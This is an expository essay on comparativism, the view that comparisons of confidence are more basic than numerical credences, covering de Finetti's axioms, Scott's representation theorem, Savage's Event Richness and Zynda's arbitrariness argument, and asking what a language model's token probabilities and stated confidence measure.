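# Comparative confidence and numerical credence in language models

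## What does it mean to put comparisons of confidence before numbers?

A driver stakes her life every morning on her car's brakes working. She also believes that nuclear fusion is a viable source of energy, but she would not stake her life on that. She is surer of the brakes than of fusion. If asked for percentages, she might have none to give, or she might make up a pair and give a different pair the next day. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* uses a physicist with these two beliefs to show how coarse the plain notion of belief is. Saying only that she believes both claims leaves out the difference in confidence that matters when she drives.

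Comparativism is the view that being more confident in one claim than in another is more basic than having a numerical degree of belief in either, and that the numbers only represent how claims are ordered by confidence. Its roots in the philosophy of probability go back about a century. The view is also relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce several kinds of numbers and it is unclear whether any of them is a degree of belief.

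A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, such as that fusion is viable, and it is true or false. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow is 70% confident of rain. Comparative confidence relates two propositions. A person can be more confident in one than in the other, less confident in it, or equally confident in both, and this relation does not come in degrees. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew the general distinction in 1950 with the example of heat. One can call a room warm, call it warmer than the room next door, or give its temperature. Believing that fusion is viable is like calling the room warm, being more confident of it than of another proposition is like calling the room warmer than the one next door, and having a credence of 0.9 in it is like giving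 the temperature.

The notation A ≻ B means that a person is more confident in A than in B, A ~ B means that she is equally confident in both, and A ≽ B means that she is at least as confident in A as in B. Her confidence ordering consists of all her comparisons over a set of propositions. An ordering may have gaps. For example, someone may be more confident that human activity has warmed the climate than that it has not, and more confident that the Democrats will lose the next presidential election than that they will win, but have no view on whether human-caused warming is more likely than a Democratic loss. *Comparative Learning* (Eva 2023) treats such a gap as the absence of any judgment. A gap therefore differs from a tie, because a person who judges A ~ B has compared the two and is equally confident in both.

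Goodman (2024) argues that the degrees of what people ordinarily call being "confident", in the word's main everyday use, are not subjective probabilities, although philosophers commonly define credence as level of confidence. If he is right, asking a person "which of these are you more confident in?" may produce an ordering of something other than credence, and the same would be true of asking a language model that learned the word from everyday text.

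### Which explains which

Both sides of the debate agree that the two kinds of attitude go together. As Elliott points out in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief*, someone who is x% confident in A and y% confident in B is more confident in A exactly when x is greater than y. The two sides disagree about which attitude explains the other. If degrees come first, the driver has some credence in her brakes and a lower credence in fusion, whether or not she can report them, and she is surer of the brakes because her credence in them is higher. Comparativists think the driver's comparisons come first, among these two propositions and a great many others, and that any statement about her credences is true only in virtue of those comparisons. In *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, Elliott describes a credence on this picture as a kind of index, a number that marks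 where a proposition sits in the person's overall ranking. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, says that comparativists regard numerical degree of belief as a useful fiction and comparative belief as real.

In *The Bases of Probability* (1940), the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed one way to derive numerical probabilities from comparisons of confidence alone. His method uses n mutually exclusive and equally probable alternatives, like the tickets in a fair lottery with one winner. Suppose the lottery has ten tickets, and a person is at least as confident that it will rain tomorrow as she is that the winner is among six given tickets, but no more confident of rain than that the winner is among seven. Her confidence in rain then lies between 6/10 and 7/10. With a hundred tickets, she might narrow it to between 63/100 and 64/100. Koopman proved from his axioms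 that the lower and upper fractions each approach a limit as n grows. If the two limits are equal, their common value is the numerical probability of rain. Otherwise, rain has only a lower and an upper probability.

Elliott prefers a different source for the numbers, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and runs through preferences. Suppose that on a person's own scale of value a dry picnic is worth 10 and a soaked one 0, and that she is indifferent between risking the picnic and having some other outcome, worth 7, for certain. Her credence in dry weather is then the distance of the sure thing from the worse outcome, divided by the distance between the better outcome and the worse:

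credence = (7 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.7

The calculation uses no comparisons of confidence, so the method undermines any argument that numbers must come from comparisons because they could come from nowhere else. It does not show that credences are more fundamental than preferences, a question Elliott deliberately leaves open.

A strict comparativist must hold that if two people rank all propositions in the same order of confidence, they can't differ in how much more confident they are of one than of another. Elliott's objections are strongest against this claim.

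### Ease, evidence and constitution

According to Eva, several eminent writers on probability have held that comparative judgments are the most "fundamental, intuitive, and psychologically basic" of our belief-like attitudes. This description combines separate claims, and one could be true without the others.

Most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier by lifting them, but would struggle to give either one's weight in kilograms, so comparisons of weight are easier to get than numerical estimates. Comparisons may also be better evidence, because a traveller's judgement that the blue case is heavier may be more trustworthy than her guess that it weighs 19 kilos. None of this suggests that weight consists in comparisons. Each suitcase could have its own mass, and the two masses would explain her judgement.

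Comparisons of confidence might come before numbers in three senses. They may be easier to elicit, they may be better evidence of what state a person is in, or they may be what credences consist in. Comparativism is only the third claim, so someone who thinks that degrees come first can accept the other two. Comparativism could also be true even if comparisons were hard to collect, as they are in bulk, where a hundred propositions make 4,950 pairs.

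An answer that is easy to give is not always good evidence either. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, imagines being asked whether he is more confident that copper will cost more than £2 a pound in 2025 or that nickel will cost more than £3. He has no opinion, so he is neither more confident in one nor equally confident in both. If forced to choose, he could still do so in a second, and his answer would look like a comparison of confidence even though he had made none. This is a problem for inferring a person's confidence ordering from forced choices. It matters for language models too, since they will usually pick one of two options when a user insists.

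### Where the view comes from

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot be ranked. In 1931 the statistician Bruno de Finetti set out conditions that an ordering must meet to match a probability function. Koopman took the relation "not more probable than" as "the conceptual germ from which the whole theory springs" and derived numerical probability from it. An event can have a numerical probability of 1 without being certain, and he thought this was because numbers represent the underlying relations only imprecisely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage tied comparisons to choice. Konek explains that Savage and de Finetti both read comparative confidence as a kind of preference, so that being more confident in A than in B is, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on A to a dollar bet on B.

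Later writers such as Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce rejected that reading. They hold that a comparison of confidence is a distinct judgment, which helps explain a person's preferences but does not reduce to them. Konek gives the example of two people in a state of nirvana. Neither cares about any outcome, so neither prefers any bet to any other, but they could still disagree about which of two things is more likely. Depending on the author, then, "comparisons come first" can mean that preferences between bets come first or that judgments of confidence do.

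Konek lists four common reasons for taking comparative belief seriously. One is psychological realism. People often have no opinion about which of two propositions is more plausible, as in the case of the metals. An ordering can leave such a pair unranked, whereas precise credences in both would rank them. Another reason is that when evidence is thin and unspecific, people ought to have such gaps, because a complete set of opinions would go beyond the evidence. A third, related reason comes from information theory. If one should adopt the least informative state that fits the evidence, that state will often be an incomplete ordering, since filling a gap always adds information. Konek quotes Joyce's complaint that precise credences can amount to pretending to have "lots and lots of information that you simply don't have." The last reason is explanatory priority, the idea that comparative beliefs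 figure in the best account of what precise credences are, and not the other way round.

Of these four reasons, only explanatory priority amounts to comparativism, and it needs its own argument. Realism, thin evidence and low informativeness count against *precise* numbers, and someone who favors numbers can respond by making them imprecise. They can describe a person with a set of credence functions instead of one. The person might then be at least 60% and at most 90% confident of rain, and two propositions are unranked whenever functions in the set disagree about their order. This approach allows for gaps in the ranking but still starts from numbers.

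### What one can read from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion is the softmax function. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

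p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then picks a token, either at random in proportion to these probabilities or simply the likeliest one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer comes out one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Developers get useful scores by training. They adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text, and then they train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

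Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives token probabilities of 0.85 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney" as the next token. The 0.85 seems to concern what text comes next, and there are reasons to doubt that it is also a credence that Canberra is the capital. The user could instead ask the model how confident it is in its answer. Its reply, such as "95%" or "fairly sure", is its stated confidence. She could also ask for a pairwise judgment, such as whether the model is more confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia or that the Danube is longer than the Rhine.

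The model generates its stated confidence and its pairwise judgment token by token, like any other text. It is easy to confuse the probability that the model produces a report with the confidence stated in that report. If the model gives the reply "95%" a probability of 0.4, then 0.95 is its reported confidence in Canberra and 0.4 is how likely it was to give that reply.

The driver has comparisons but no numbers, and nobody can look inside her head and find a probability for her next word. With a model, numbers are as easy to obtain as comparisons, at least for anyone with access to the token probabilities, but it is unclear what the numbers measure. The argument from ease is therefore weak for models. If pairwise judgments deserve special attention, it must be because they are better evidence of a model's state of confidence, if it has one, or because its credences would consist in the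 comparisons that those judgments reveal.

The first question about any given model is whether its pairwise judgments form a single consistent ordering that respects the logic of probability. Such an ordering would never rank "the Yankees are the best baseball team in New York" above "the Yankees are a baseball team", for example. The second question is whether an ordering that meets this standard, or comes close, could ground numerical credences where the model's token probabilities do not.

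## When can an ordering of confidence be represented by probabilities?

Konek introduces the mathematics that connects orderings with probabilities using the example of a game-show contestant who knows that a car is behind one of three doors, a, b or c. She is more confident that it is behind a than behind b, and more confident that it is behind b than behind c. Each door corresponds to one way things could be, which philosophers call a world, and one can treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. "The car is behind a or c" is then {a, c}. Three worlds make eight propositions, including Ω, which is true in every world, and ∅, the contradiction that the car is behind none of the doors.

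A probability function p assigns a number to every proposition. It assigns 1 to Ω and never assigns a negative number, and when X and Y cannot both be true it assigns "X or Y" the sum p(X) + p(Y). With finitely many worlds, this comes down to giving each world a weight of zero or more so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the total weight of its worlds. A probability function fully agrees with a person's confidence ordering if, for every pair of propositions,

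X ≽ Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y).

An ordering is probabilistically representable if at least one probability function fully agrees with it. A representation theorem establishes that every ordering meeting certain axioms is representable. Comparativists need such theorems because they want to derive numbers from comparisons without assuming any at the start.

### De Finetti's axioms

De Finetti's five axioms are these, with the contestant as the example.

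1. Nontriviality: Ω ≻ ∅. She is more confident that the car is behind one of the doors than that it is behind none of them.
2. Nonnegativity: X ≽ ∅ for every X. However unlikely door c seems to her, she is at least as confident in it as in the contradiction.
3. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. She ranks a above b and b above c, so she ranks a above c.
4. Totality: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, for every pair. She has a view on whether the car is more likely to be behind a than behind one of the other two doors, even if her view is that the chances are equal.
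5. Quasi-additivity: if Z is incompatible with X and with Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when "X or Z" ≽ "Y or Z". She is more confident in a than in b, so she is more confident in "a or c" than in "b or c".

Every representable ordering satisfies all five. For example, quasi-additivity holds because adding p(Z) to both sides of p(X) ≥ p(Y) preserves the inequality.

The axioms imply that nobody should be more confident in a claim than in something it entails. Suppose Y entails X, as with the two claims about the Yankees. By nonnegativity, a person is at least as confident in "X but not Y" as in the contradiction. Quasi-additivity then lets us add Y to both sides, which gives X ≽ Y.

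People sometimes seem to violate quasi-additivity. In Daniel Ellsberg's famous example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call this pattern a blatant violation, but it is one only if a preference between bets reveals a comparison of confidence. Someone who dislikes unknown odds could make the same choices and still think red and black equally likely.

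### A counterexample with five worlds

De Finetti conjectured in 1951 that his axioms were sufficient as well as necessary, so that every ordering satisfying them would be representable. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample. Suppose that exactly one of five candidates, a to e, will win an election, and that a voter makes three comparisons:

d ≻ {a, c}

{b, c} ≻ {a, d}

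{a, e} ≻ {c, d}

She is more confident that d will win than that the winner will be a or c, and so on. If some probability function fully agrees with her, then, with each letter now standing for that candidate's probability of winning,

d > a + c

b + c > a + d

a + e > c + d

Adding up the left sides and the right sides gives

a + b + c + d + e > 2a + 2c + 2d

and taking a + c + d from both sides leaves

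b + e > a + c + d.

Any probability function that fits her three comparisons therefore makes {b, e} more probable than {a, c, d}. But she can satisfy all of de Finetti's axioms and still rank {b, e} at or below {a, c, d}.

The ordering can be built from a lottery with 157 tickets, of which 9 are marked a, 20 b, 29 c, 39 d and 60 e. Every proposition is first ranked by the number of its tickets. The three comparisons then hold by one ticket each, with 39 against 38, 49 against 48 and 69 against 68. {b, e} has 80 tickets and {a, c, d} has 77. No other proposition has between 77 and 80, so these two are adjacent in the ranking. The last step is to swap them and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

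The result is still a complete ranking without loops, since swapping two neighbours cannot create a loop, and Ω and ∅ are still at the top and bottom. Quasi-additivity also still holds. {b, e} and {a, c, d} share no worlds and together contain all five, so no world can be added to both or removed from both, and the axiom doesn't tie this comparison to any other. The new ordering satisfies all five axioms, yet no probability function fully agrees with it. Ranking the two propositions as equal instead of swapping them would have the same effect.

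The problem comes from the 2a, 2c and 2d in the sum. Propositions can't be counted twice as probabilities can, because "a or a" is just a. Ibeling and colleagues show that quasi-additivity supports the same steps of reasoning as ordinary addition when the propositions are mutually incompatible, but not when they overlap, as the voter's do.

### The same number of truths in every world

The mathematicians Conder and Slinko credit Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with also discovering an infinite set of further axioms that, together with de Finetti's, are necessary and sufficient for an ordering to be represented by probabilities. Later writers have mostly used the version that the logician Dana Scott published in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964).

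The voter's four comparisons show the idea. In each row she is more confident in the proposition on the left.

| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| {d} | {a, c} |
| {b, c} | {a, d} |
| {a, e} | {c, d} |
| {a, c, d} | {b, e} |

If candidate a wins, two propositions on the left are true, {a, e} and {a, c, d}, and two on the right, {a, c} and {a, d}. If c or d wins, two are true on each side, and if b or e wins, one is true on each side. So whoever wins, the two columns contain the same number of true propositions. If each proposition were a slip of paper worth £1 when true, the left-hand slips would always have the same total value as the right-hand slips. Yet in every row the voter is more confident in the left-hand proposition.

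Scott's axiom rules this out. It applies to any two lists of propositions, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, that contain the same number of truths in every world. A proposition may appear more than once in a list. Under the axiom, if a person is at least as confident in each Xᵢ as in the matching Yᵢ, then she is equally confident in Xᵢ and Yᵢ for every i.

Scott's theorem is that, with finitely many worlds, an ordering is probabilistically representable if and only if it satisfies nontriviality, nonnegativity, totality and Scott's axiom. Transitivity and quasi-additivity don't need to be listed separately because they are special cases of Scott's axiom. For transitivity, the lists are X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X. They contain the same propositions, so they have the same number of truths in every world. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z but Z ≻ X, the first list is ranked at least as high as the second in every position and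 higher in one, which Scott's axiom forbids. For quasi-additivity, the lists are X, "Y or Z" and Y, "X or Z".

A representable ordering must satisfy the axiom because if two lists have the same number of truths in every world, their probabilities have the same sum. The X's therefore cannot all be at least as probable as their partners with one of them more probable. It is harder to prove that any ordering meeting the conditions has a matching probability function, and the proof does so by representing the comparisons geometrically.

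We can write each proposition as a row of 0s and 1s, with one entry per world. In the game show, a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0). Subtracting b from a gives (1, −1, 0), which we can read as a gamble that wins £1 if the car is behind a and loses £1 if it is behind b. For any propositions X and Y, the contestant should find the gamble X − Y acceptable when X ≽ Y and unacceptable when Y ≻ X. The set A contains every sum of non-negative multiples of acceptable gambles, and the set U contains every weighted average of unacceptable gambles.

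Suppose A and U had a point in common. Then some mixture of acceptable gambles would equal some mixture of unacceptable ones. Because the gambles' entries are all 0, 1 or −1, we can write this equality with whole-number multipliers and list each comparison as many times as its multiplier. Rearranging gives two paired lists of propositions with the same number of truths in every world. The person is at least as confident in each proposition on one list as in its partner on the other, and more confident in at least one. Scott's axiom rules out such lists, so if the ordering satisfies the axiom, A and U have no point in common.

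Both sets are convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points. A standard theorem of geometry then gives a hyperplane that separates them, which is a flat boundary such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. This boundary corresponds to one weight for each world, such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at least zero for every gamble in A and below zero for every gamble in U. By nonnegativity no weight is negative, and by nontriviality the weights are not all zero. Dividing each weight by their total makes them add up to 1, so they form a probability function. By totality, every pair satisfies either X ≽ Y or Y ≻ X. If X ≽ Y, the weighted sum for X − Y is at least zero, so p(X) ≥ p(Y). If Y ≻ X, it is below zero, so p(Y) > p(X).

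It also follows that if a complete ordering satisfies nontriviality and nonnegativity but has no matching function, a finite list of its comparisons proves this, as the voter's four do. The list can be long. Ibeling and colleagues draw on results by Peter Fishburn, who showed that for any number m ≥ 6 of worlds, there are unrepresentable orderings that satisfy de Finetti's axioms and need at least m − 1 distinct comparisons to be proved unrepresentable. Looking for loops among three propositions, or for any other pattern of fixed size, will therefore miss some incoherent orderings. Ten worlds already give 1,024 propositions and 523,776 pairs of propositions.

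### One ordering, many functions

Suppose that the contestant is also more confident that the car is behind b or c than that it is behind a. De Finetti's axioms then settle the rest of her ordering:

Ω ≻ {a, b} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {b, c} ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ ∅

She has now ranked everything there is to rank, and the ordering is representable. But it does not determine her probabilities. Two functions that fully agree with it are

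| | a | b | c | {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Second function | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

and there are infinitely many others. Since a is the likeliest of three doors, its probability must be above 1/3. Since it is less likely than the other two together, it must be below 1/2. Any value in between will do. By similar reasoning b may lie anywhere between 1/4 and 1/2, and c anywhere between 0 and 1/3.

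On the first function, a is more than twice as likely as c, while on the second it is about one and a half times as likely. The gap between b and c is bigger than the gap between a and b on the first function, but smaller on the second. The two functions can also lead to different choices. If a ticket costs 42p and pays £1 when the car is behind a, someone who wants to maximise her expected winnings should buy it if she uses the first function and refuse it if she uses the second.

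Ibeling and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which a proposition has probability 2/3 on one function and 3/5 on another. Both functions rank the proposition above its negation, and the only other propositions are Ω and ∅, so the two functions give the same ordering. Yet the proposition is exactly twice as likely as its negation only on the first function. In both examples, more than one function fits the ordering because its comparisons are strict, and a strict inequality can hold by a wide margin or a narrow one. Ties allow fewer functions. If the contestant were equally confident in all three doors, only one function would fit, with 1/3 for each.

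### What would fix the numbers

Savage got a unique probability function by assuming that a person compares a very large number of propositions. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) calls his condition Event Richness. In terms of confidence, it requires that whenever a person ranks X above Z, she can divide Ω into finitely many pieces, each so small that she would still rank X above "Z or this piece". Savage argued that coin tosses can supply the pieces. If she is more confident in X than in Z, she can imagine tossing a coin, not necessarily a fair one, so many times that, for any particular sequence of heads and tails, she would still be more confident in X than in "Z or exactly this sequence comes up".

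Together with de Finetti's axioms, Event Richness guarantees that for every number n the person can divide Ω into n pieces in which she is equally confident. Let k(X, n) be the largest number of these pieces that she finds no more likely, taken together, than X. Then

p(X) = lim k(X, n) / n as n goes to infinity.

This is close to Koopman's method, except that the lottery tickets now come from the ordering itself. Neth compares it to measuring the area of a shape by laying finer and finer grids over it and counting squares. For the contestant, the sixteen equally likely sequences of four coin tosses would be enough to distinguish the two functions in the table. If she is more confident that the car is behind a than that one of seven given sequences will come up, her probability for a must be above 7/16, or about 0.44, which rules out 0.40 but not 0.45.

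Savage's theorem does not need Scott's axiom as a separate assumption. The voter's case suggests why. She cannot count candidate a twice, but she can use two tosses of a fair coin to divide "a wins" into four separate, equally likely propositions. If she does the same for all five candidates, she has enough copies to do the sum using quasi-additivity alone, and de Finetti's axioms then require her to rank {b, e} above {a, c, d}.

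Neth's own contribution is a way to learn the ordering from a person's preferences between bets, as Savage did, but with much weaker assumptions. Savage assumed that the person's preferences over all options are complete and transitive, and that they follow a principle that many people violate. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, some people prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No assignment of values to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected value. Neth's conditions restrict only preferences between simple bets with one better and one worse outcome. For example, a person who would rather bet one dollar on X than on Y should not switch when the stake is two dollars, and should consider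 a prize for certain at least as good as the same prize given only on some condition.

He proves that five such conditions hold exactly when the resulting ordering satisfies de Finetti's axioms. Adding Event Richness yields a unique probability function. Someone who has Allais's preferences or finds most of her options incomparable can therefore still have precise probabilities.

Event Richness requires infinitely many worlds. If there were finitely many, some proposition X would be the least likely of those ranked above ∅. The person would then have to divide Ω into pieces that were all less likely than X, so every piece would have to be as unlikely as ∅, and together they could not make up Ω. Neth concedes that rationality does not plausibly require anyone to divide possibilities so finely. He takes the condition to describe when an ordering fixes precise numbers, and he suggests that a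 person whose ordering fails it may still have comparisons of confidence. This leaves open whether comparisons are the more basic attitude.

He also mentions a weaker condition, that an ordering over finitely many worlds be extendable to one that satisfies Event Richness. This does not restore uniqueness, because the contestant's ordering can be extended to one where a gets 0.45 and to another where it gets 0.40, and her ordering of the eight propositions gives no reason to prefer either.

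### Orderings with gaps

The contestant, as Konek first describes her, ranks a above b and b above c. She has no view on any other non-trivial comparison, including whether the car is likelier to be behind a than behind either b or c. Her ordering violates totality, so no single function fully agrees with it, but some functions agree with it in a weaker sense. A function *strongly agrees* with an ordering if p(X) ≥ p(Y) whenever X ≽ Y, and p(X) > p(Y) whenever X ≻ Y. Where the ordering doesn't compare X and Y, the function may rank them either way. The first function in the table strongly agrees with her ordering, and so does one that gives the doors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although only the second makes a likelier than {b, c}.

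Strong agreement is a useful standard when a person or a language model has been asked to make only some of the possible comparisons. Pairs that were not asked about then don't count against the ordering, and one can check whether any probability function is compatible with the answers so far.

The other approach is to represent the whole ordering, gaps included, with a set of probability functions. A set P fully agrees with an ordering if

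X ≽ Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y) for every p in P.

The set containing just (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) ranks a above b and b above c, because both functions do. The functions rank a and {b, c} in opposite orders, so the set leaves that pair unranked, as Konek's contestant does. But both functions also rank {a, c} above {b, c}, a pair on which she abstains. Every probability function that ranks a above b does the same, so no set of them represents her ordering. To be representable by a set, she can leave a and {b, c} unranked, but she must rank {a, c} above {b, c}, which already follows from her ranking a above b.

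The general condition is related to Scott's axiom. It applies to two lists that have the same number of truths in every world. One list consists of X₁ to Xₙ and k copies of A, and the other consists of Y₁ to Yₙ and k copies of B. If a person is at least as confident in each Xᵢ as in the matching Yᵢ, she must be at least as confident in B as in A, to offset any difference between the Xs and the Ys. In the example, X₁ is a, Y₁ is b, A is {b, c} and B is {a, c}, with one copy of each. Konek reports two proofs, from 1992 and 2014, that this condition is necessary and sufficient for representation by a set, given nontriviality, nonnegativity and the trivial requirement that X ≽ X.

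Gaps in the ordering also expose a flaw in the usual definition of X ≻ Y as "X ≽ Y and not Y ≽ X". Suppose you have just learned that Y entails X, but have no idea whether X also entails Y. You are at least as confident in X as in Y, but you are not ready to say either that they are equally likely or that X is more likely. Under the usual definition, you still count as more confident in X. Konek recommends recording "at least as confident" and "more confident" as two separate relations. He left open exactly which conditions allow one function to strongly agree with an ordering. Mierzewski (2025) answers this question in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single probability function to represent a pair of relations, one strict and one non-strict.

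### How far are comparisons from numbers?

People often recommend comparisons as the simpler, qualitative part of probability. Ibeling and colleagues test that idea by treating different ways of talking about probability as formal languages. The simplest can express only that one proposition is at least as likely as another. A richer one can also compare sums, so it can express that A is at least twice as likely as B. Another can compare conditional probabilities, as in "A is at least as likely given B as C is given D". The richest allows any combination of sums and products of probabilities.

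Adding sums to the plain language makes it much more expressive. Any two different probability functions disagree about some statement in the language with sums. In the game show, 3/7 lies between 0.40 and 0.45, so the two functions in the table disagree about whether seven times the probability of a is more than three times the probability of Ω. The contestant's ordering did not settle such comparisons.

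Yet sums do not make the reasoning harder, by a standard measure of difficulty. Deciding whether any probability function makes a given set of statements true is NP-complete, with or without sums. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The language with sums is simpler in one respect, since a short list of axioms captures all its valid reasoning. Ibeling and colleagues prove that for plain comparisons no finite list of axiom patterns is enough, unless one adds a powerful rule of inference. The rule lets a reasoner suppose that some new proposition divides an old one into two equally likely halves, much as a coin toss would.

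The real jump comes with multiplication, including forms of it that contain no numbers. Suppose that someone is equally confident in "A and B" and in its negation, and that she finds A exactly as likely given B as B is on its own. The first judgment makes the probability of "A and B" equal to 1/2. The second makes 1/2 divided by p(B) equal to p(B), so

p(B)² = 1/2, and p(B) = 1/√2.

These two judgments of equality fix an irrational number. Comparisons and sums alone cannot do this, because if any probability function satisfies them, so does one with only rational values. Statements that two claims are independent, or that one makes another more likely, also involve multiplication. Once such statements are allowed, deciding whether a set of them is satisfiable becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Researchers conjecture,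 but have not proved, that this is harder than any problem in NP.

Ibeling and colleagues conclude that the distinction between adding and multiplying is much clearer than the one between qualitative and quantitative. Their results weaken the argument for using comparisons instead of numbers because they are simpler. A confidence ordering that satisfies Scott's axiom already involves a good deal of arithmetic, since the axiom is about sums.

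They are cautious about the practical case too. Comparisons appear to be more stable over time than point estimates, but people's ordinary comparisons often violate even the rule that a claim cannot be likelier than something it entails. They suggest that comparisons tend to be robust because small random disturbances rarely reverse them. If so, the robustness depends on how far apart the two likelihoods are and has little to do with the absence of numbers. They expect "A and B are equally likely" to be a less stable judgment than "C is more than twice as likely as D".

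## Are comparisons really more basic than degrees of belief?

A representation theorem doesn't settle whether an ordering of confidence explains the matching numbers or the numbers explain the ordering, because a person whose credences were more basic would also have a matching ordering. Comparativists need a further argument, and the best-known one starts from the fact that many different sets of numbers would describe the same person equally well.

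### Many models, one ordering

Take again the person whose credence in dry weather came out at 0.7 because she was indifferent between risking a picnic, worth 10 if dry and 0 if soaked, and having an outcome worth 7 for certain. That calculation relies on expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, which values an option by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that other numbers fit such preferences just as well, as Elliott explains in *How to Read a Representor* (2025). Multiply each of her credences by 9 and add 1, so that dry weather gets 7.3 and wet weather gets 3.7. Then change the rule for valuing options. Multiply each utility by the new number, subtract the utility once, and add up the results:

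picnic: (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63

sure outcome: (7.3 × 7 − 7) + (3.7 × 7 − 7) = 63

She comes out indifferent again. The new rule gives every option nine times its old value, so it always predicts the same preferences.

If both models fit everything she prefers, it seems arbitrary to insist that 0.7 is her real degree of belief and 7.3 is not. Zynda considered treating only what the models share as real, in which case degree of belief "becomes a purely ordinal notion". People reason this way about temperature. 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C, because the ratio does not hold in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 86 and 59. Stefánsson, whom Elliott quotes, adds the converse principle that any feature shared by all models of a real phenomenon is real. If both principles hold, her comparisons are real and the numbers are a matter of convention.

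This argument proves too much. Zynda's two models share more than an ordering. If a credence rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.8, the second rise is twice the first, and it still is after one multiplies each credence by 9 and adds 1. Squaring the new numbers would remove that feature too, provided that one adjusts the rule again. But one could equally replace each credence with 1 minus itself, which reverses the ordering, and adjust the rule to match. As Elliott points out, any transformation that can be undone will work, because the new rule can undo it before calculating. So if only what all such models share were real, the ordering of confidence would not be real either.

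Lengths work the same way. We could label rods with numbers that multiply when the rods are laid end to end. Rods of 2 and 3 metres might get the labels 4 and 8, and the rod made by joining them would get 32. "Twice as long" is still meaningful even though we could use this scale. Elliott concludes that we have to fix how the numbers will be used before asking which of their features matter. Once we fix the expected utility rule, ratios of probabilities matter, because changing them generally changes which options a person should prefer.

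Another common motive for comparativism is the idea that there is nothing "0.69-ish" about anyone's confidence, as Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield put it in 2022. Elliott replies that opponents of comparativism agree, since hardly anyone thinks there are literally real numbers in the head. Both sides hold that the numbers represent something non-numerical, but they disagree about whether they represent anything more than comparisons of confidence.

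Elliott takes an argument from loops more seriously. It seems possible for someone to be more confident in A than in B, more confident in B than in C, and more confident in C than in A. Degrees of belief can't form such a loop, because degrees must be ordered. So comparisons can't always derive from degrees. Elliott is inclined to accept this conclusion, but it doesn't follow that degrees derive from comparisons, because both could derive from something else, such as the person's whole state of belief.

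### Does matching the numbers mean having them?

Konek distinguishes three accounts of how credences might arise from comparisons. On the measurement-theoretic account, credences measure a system of comparisons as metres measure a system of lengths. The decision-theoretic account links comparisons to credences through the preferences between options that the comparisons support. Konek introduces the third account, which he calls epistemic interpretivism. On this account, credences are part of an interpretation of the person that makes sense of her comparisons as opinions about what is true, regardless of what she wants.

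All three accounts use representation theorems. Alan Hájek, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, and Michael Titelbaum have all criticised this approach on the grounds that a person whom a probability function represents need not have those probabilities as her credences. The finishing order in a race may happen to match the runners' ages, but that doesn't make it a measure of age. The problem is worse when many functions match. If the squares of someone's supposed credences rank every pair of propositions the same way as the credences do, a theorem that mentions only probability functions gives no reason to say that she has the probabilities rather than their squares.

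On the measurement-theoretic account, the comparativist can reply that the objection depends on a hidden fact that doesn't exist. A rod has a certain length in metres because of how it compares with other rods, given an agreed scale, and no investigation could reveal that its "real" length was the square of that number. Likewise, to have a credence of 0.7 in rain would just be to have an ordering in which rain occupies a certain place. People use the probability scale rather than its square for convenience, just as they use metres.

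This reply creates a problem for anyone who hoped to show that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. According to Stefánsson, that thesis amounts to the claim that ideally rational people have probabilistically representable orderings. Defending it therefore requires showing that rational comparisons must satisfy the axioms, which the theorem can't establish. An interpretivist must instead show that the probabilities are part of the *best* interpretation of the person, not just a possible one.

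The reply also assumes that a person's ordering fixes everything about how strongly she believes things. Most of the later debate concerns that assumption.

### Twice as confident

Sally, a character from Elliott's examples, is about to roll an ordinary die. It seems natural to say she is five times as confident that it will land on two or more as that it will land on one. Meacham and Weisberg objected that comparativists can't make sense of this. A comparison captures only that she is more confident in the first outcome. Probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6 fit it, but so do their squares, 25/36 and 1/36, which have a ratio of 25 to 1.

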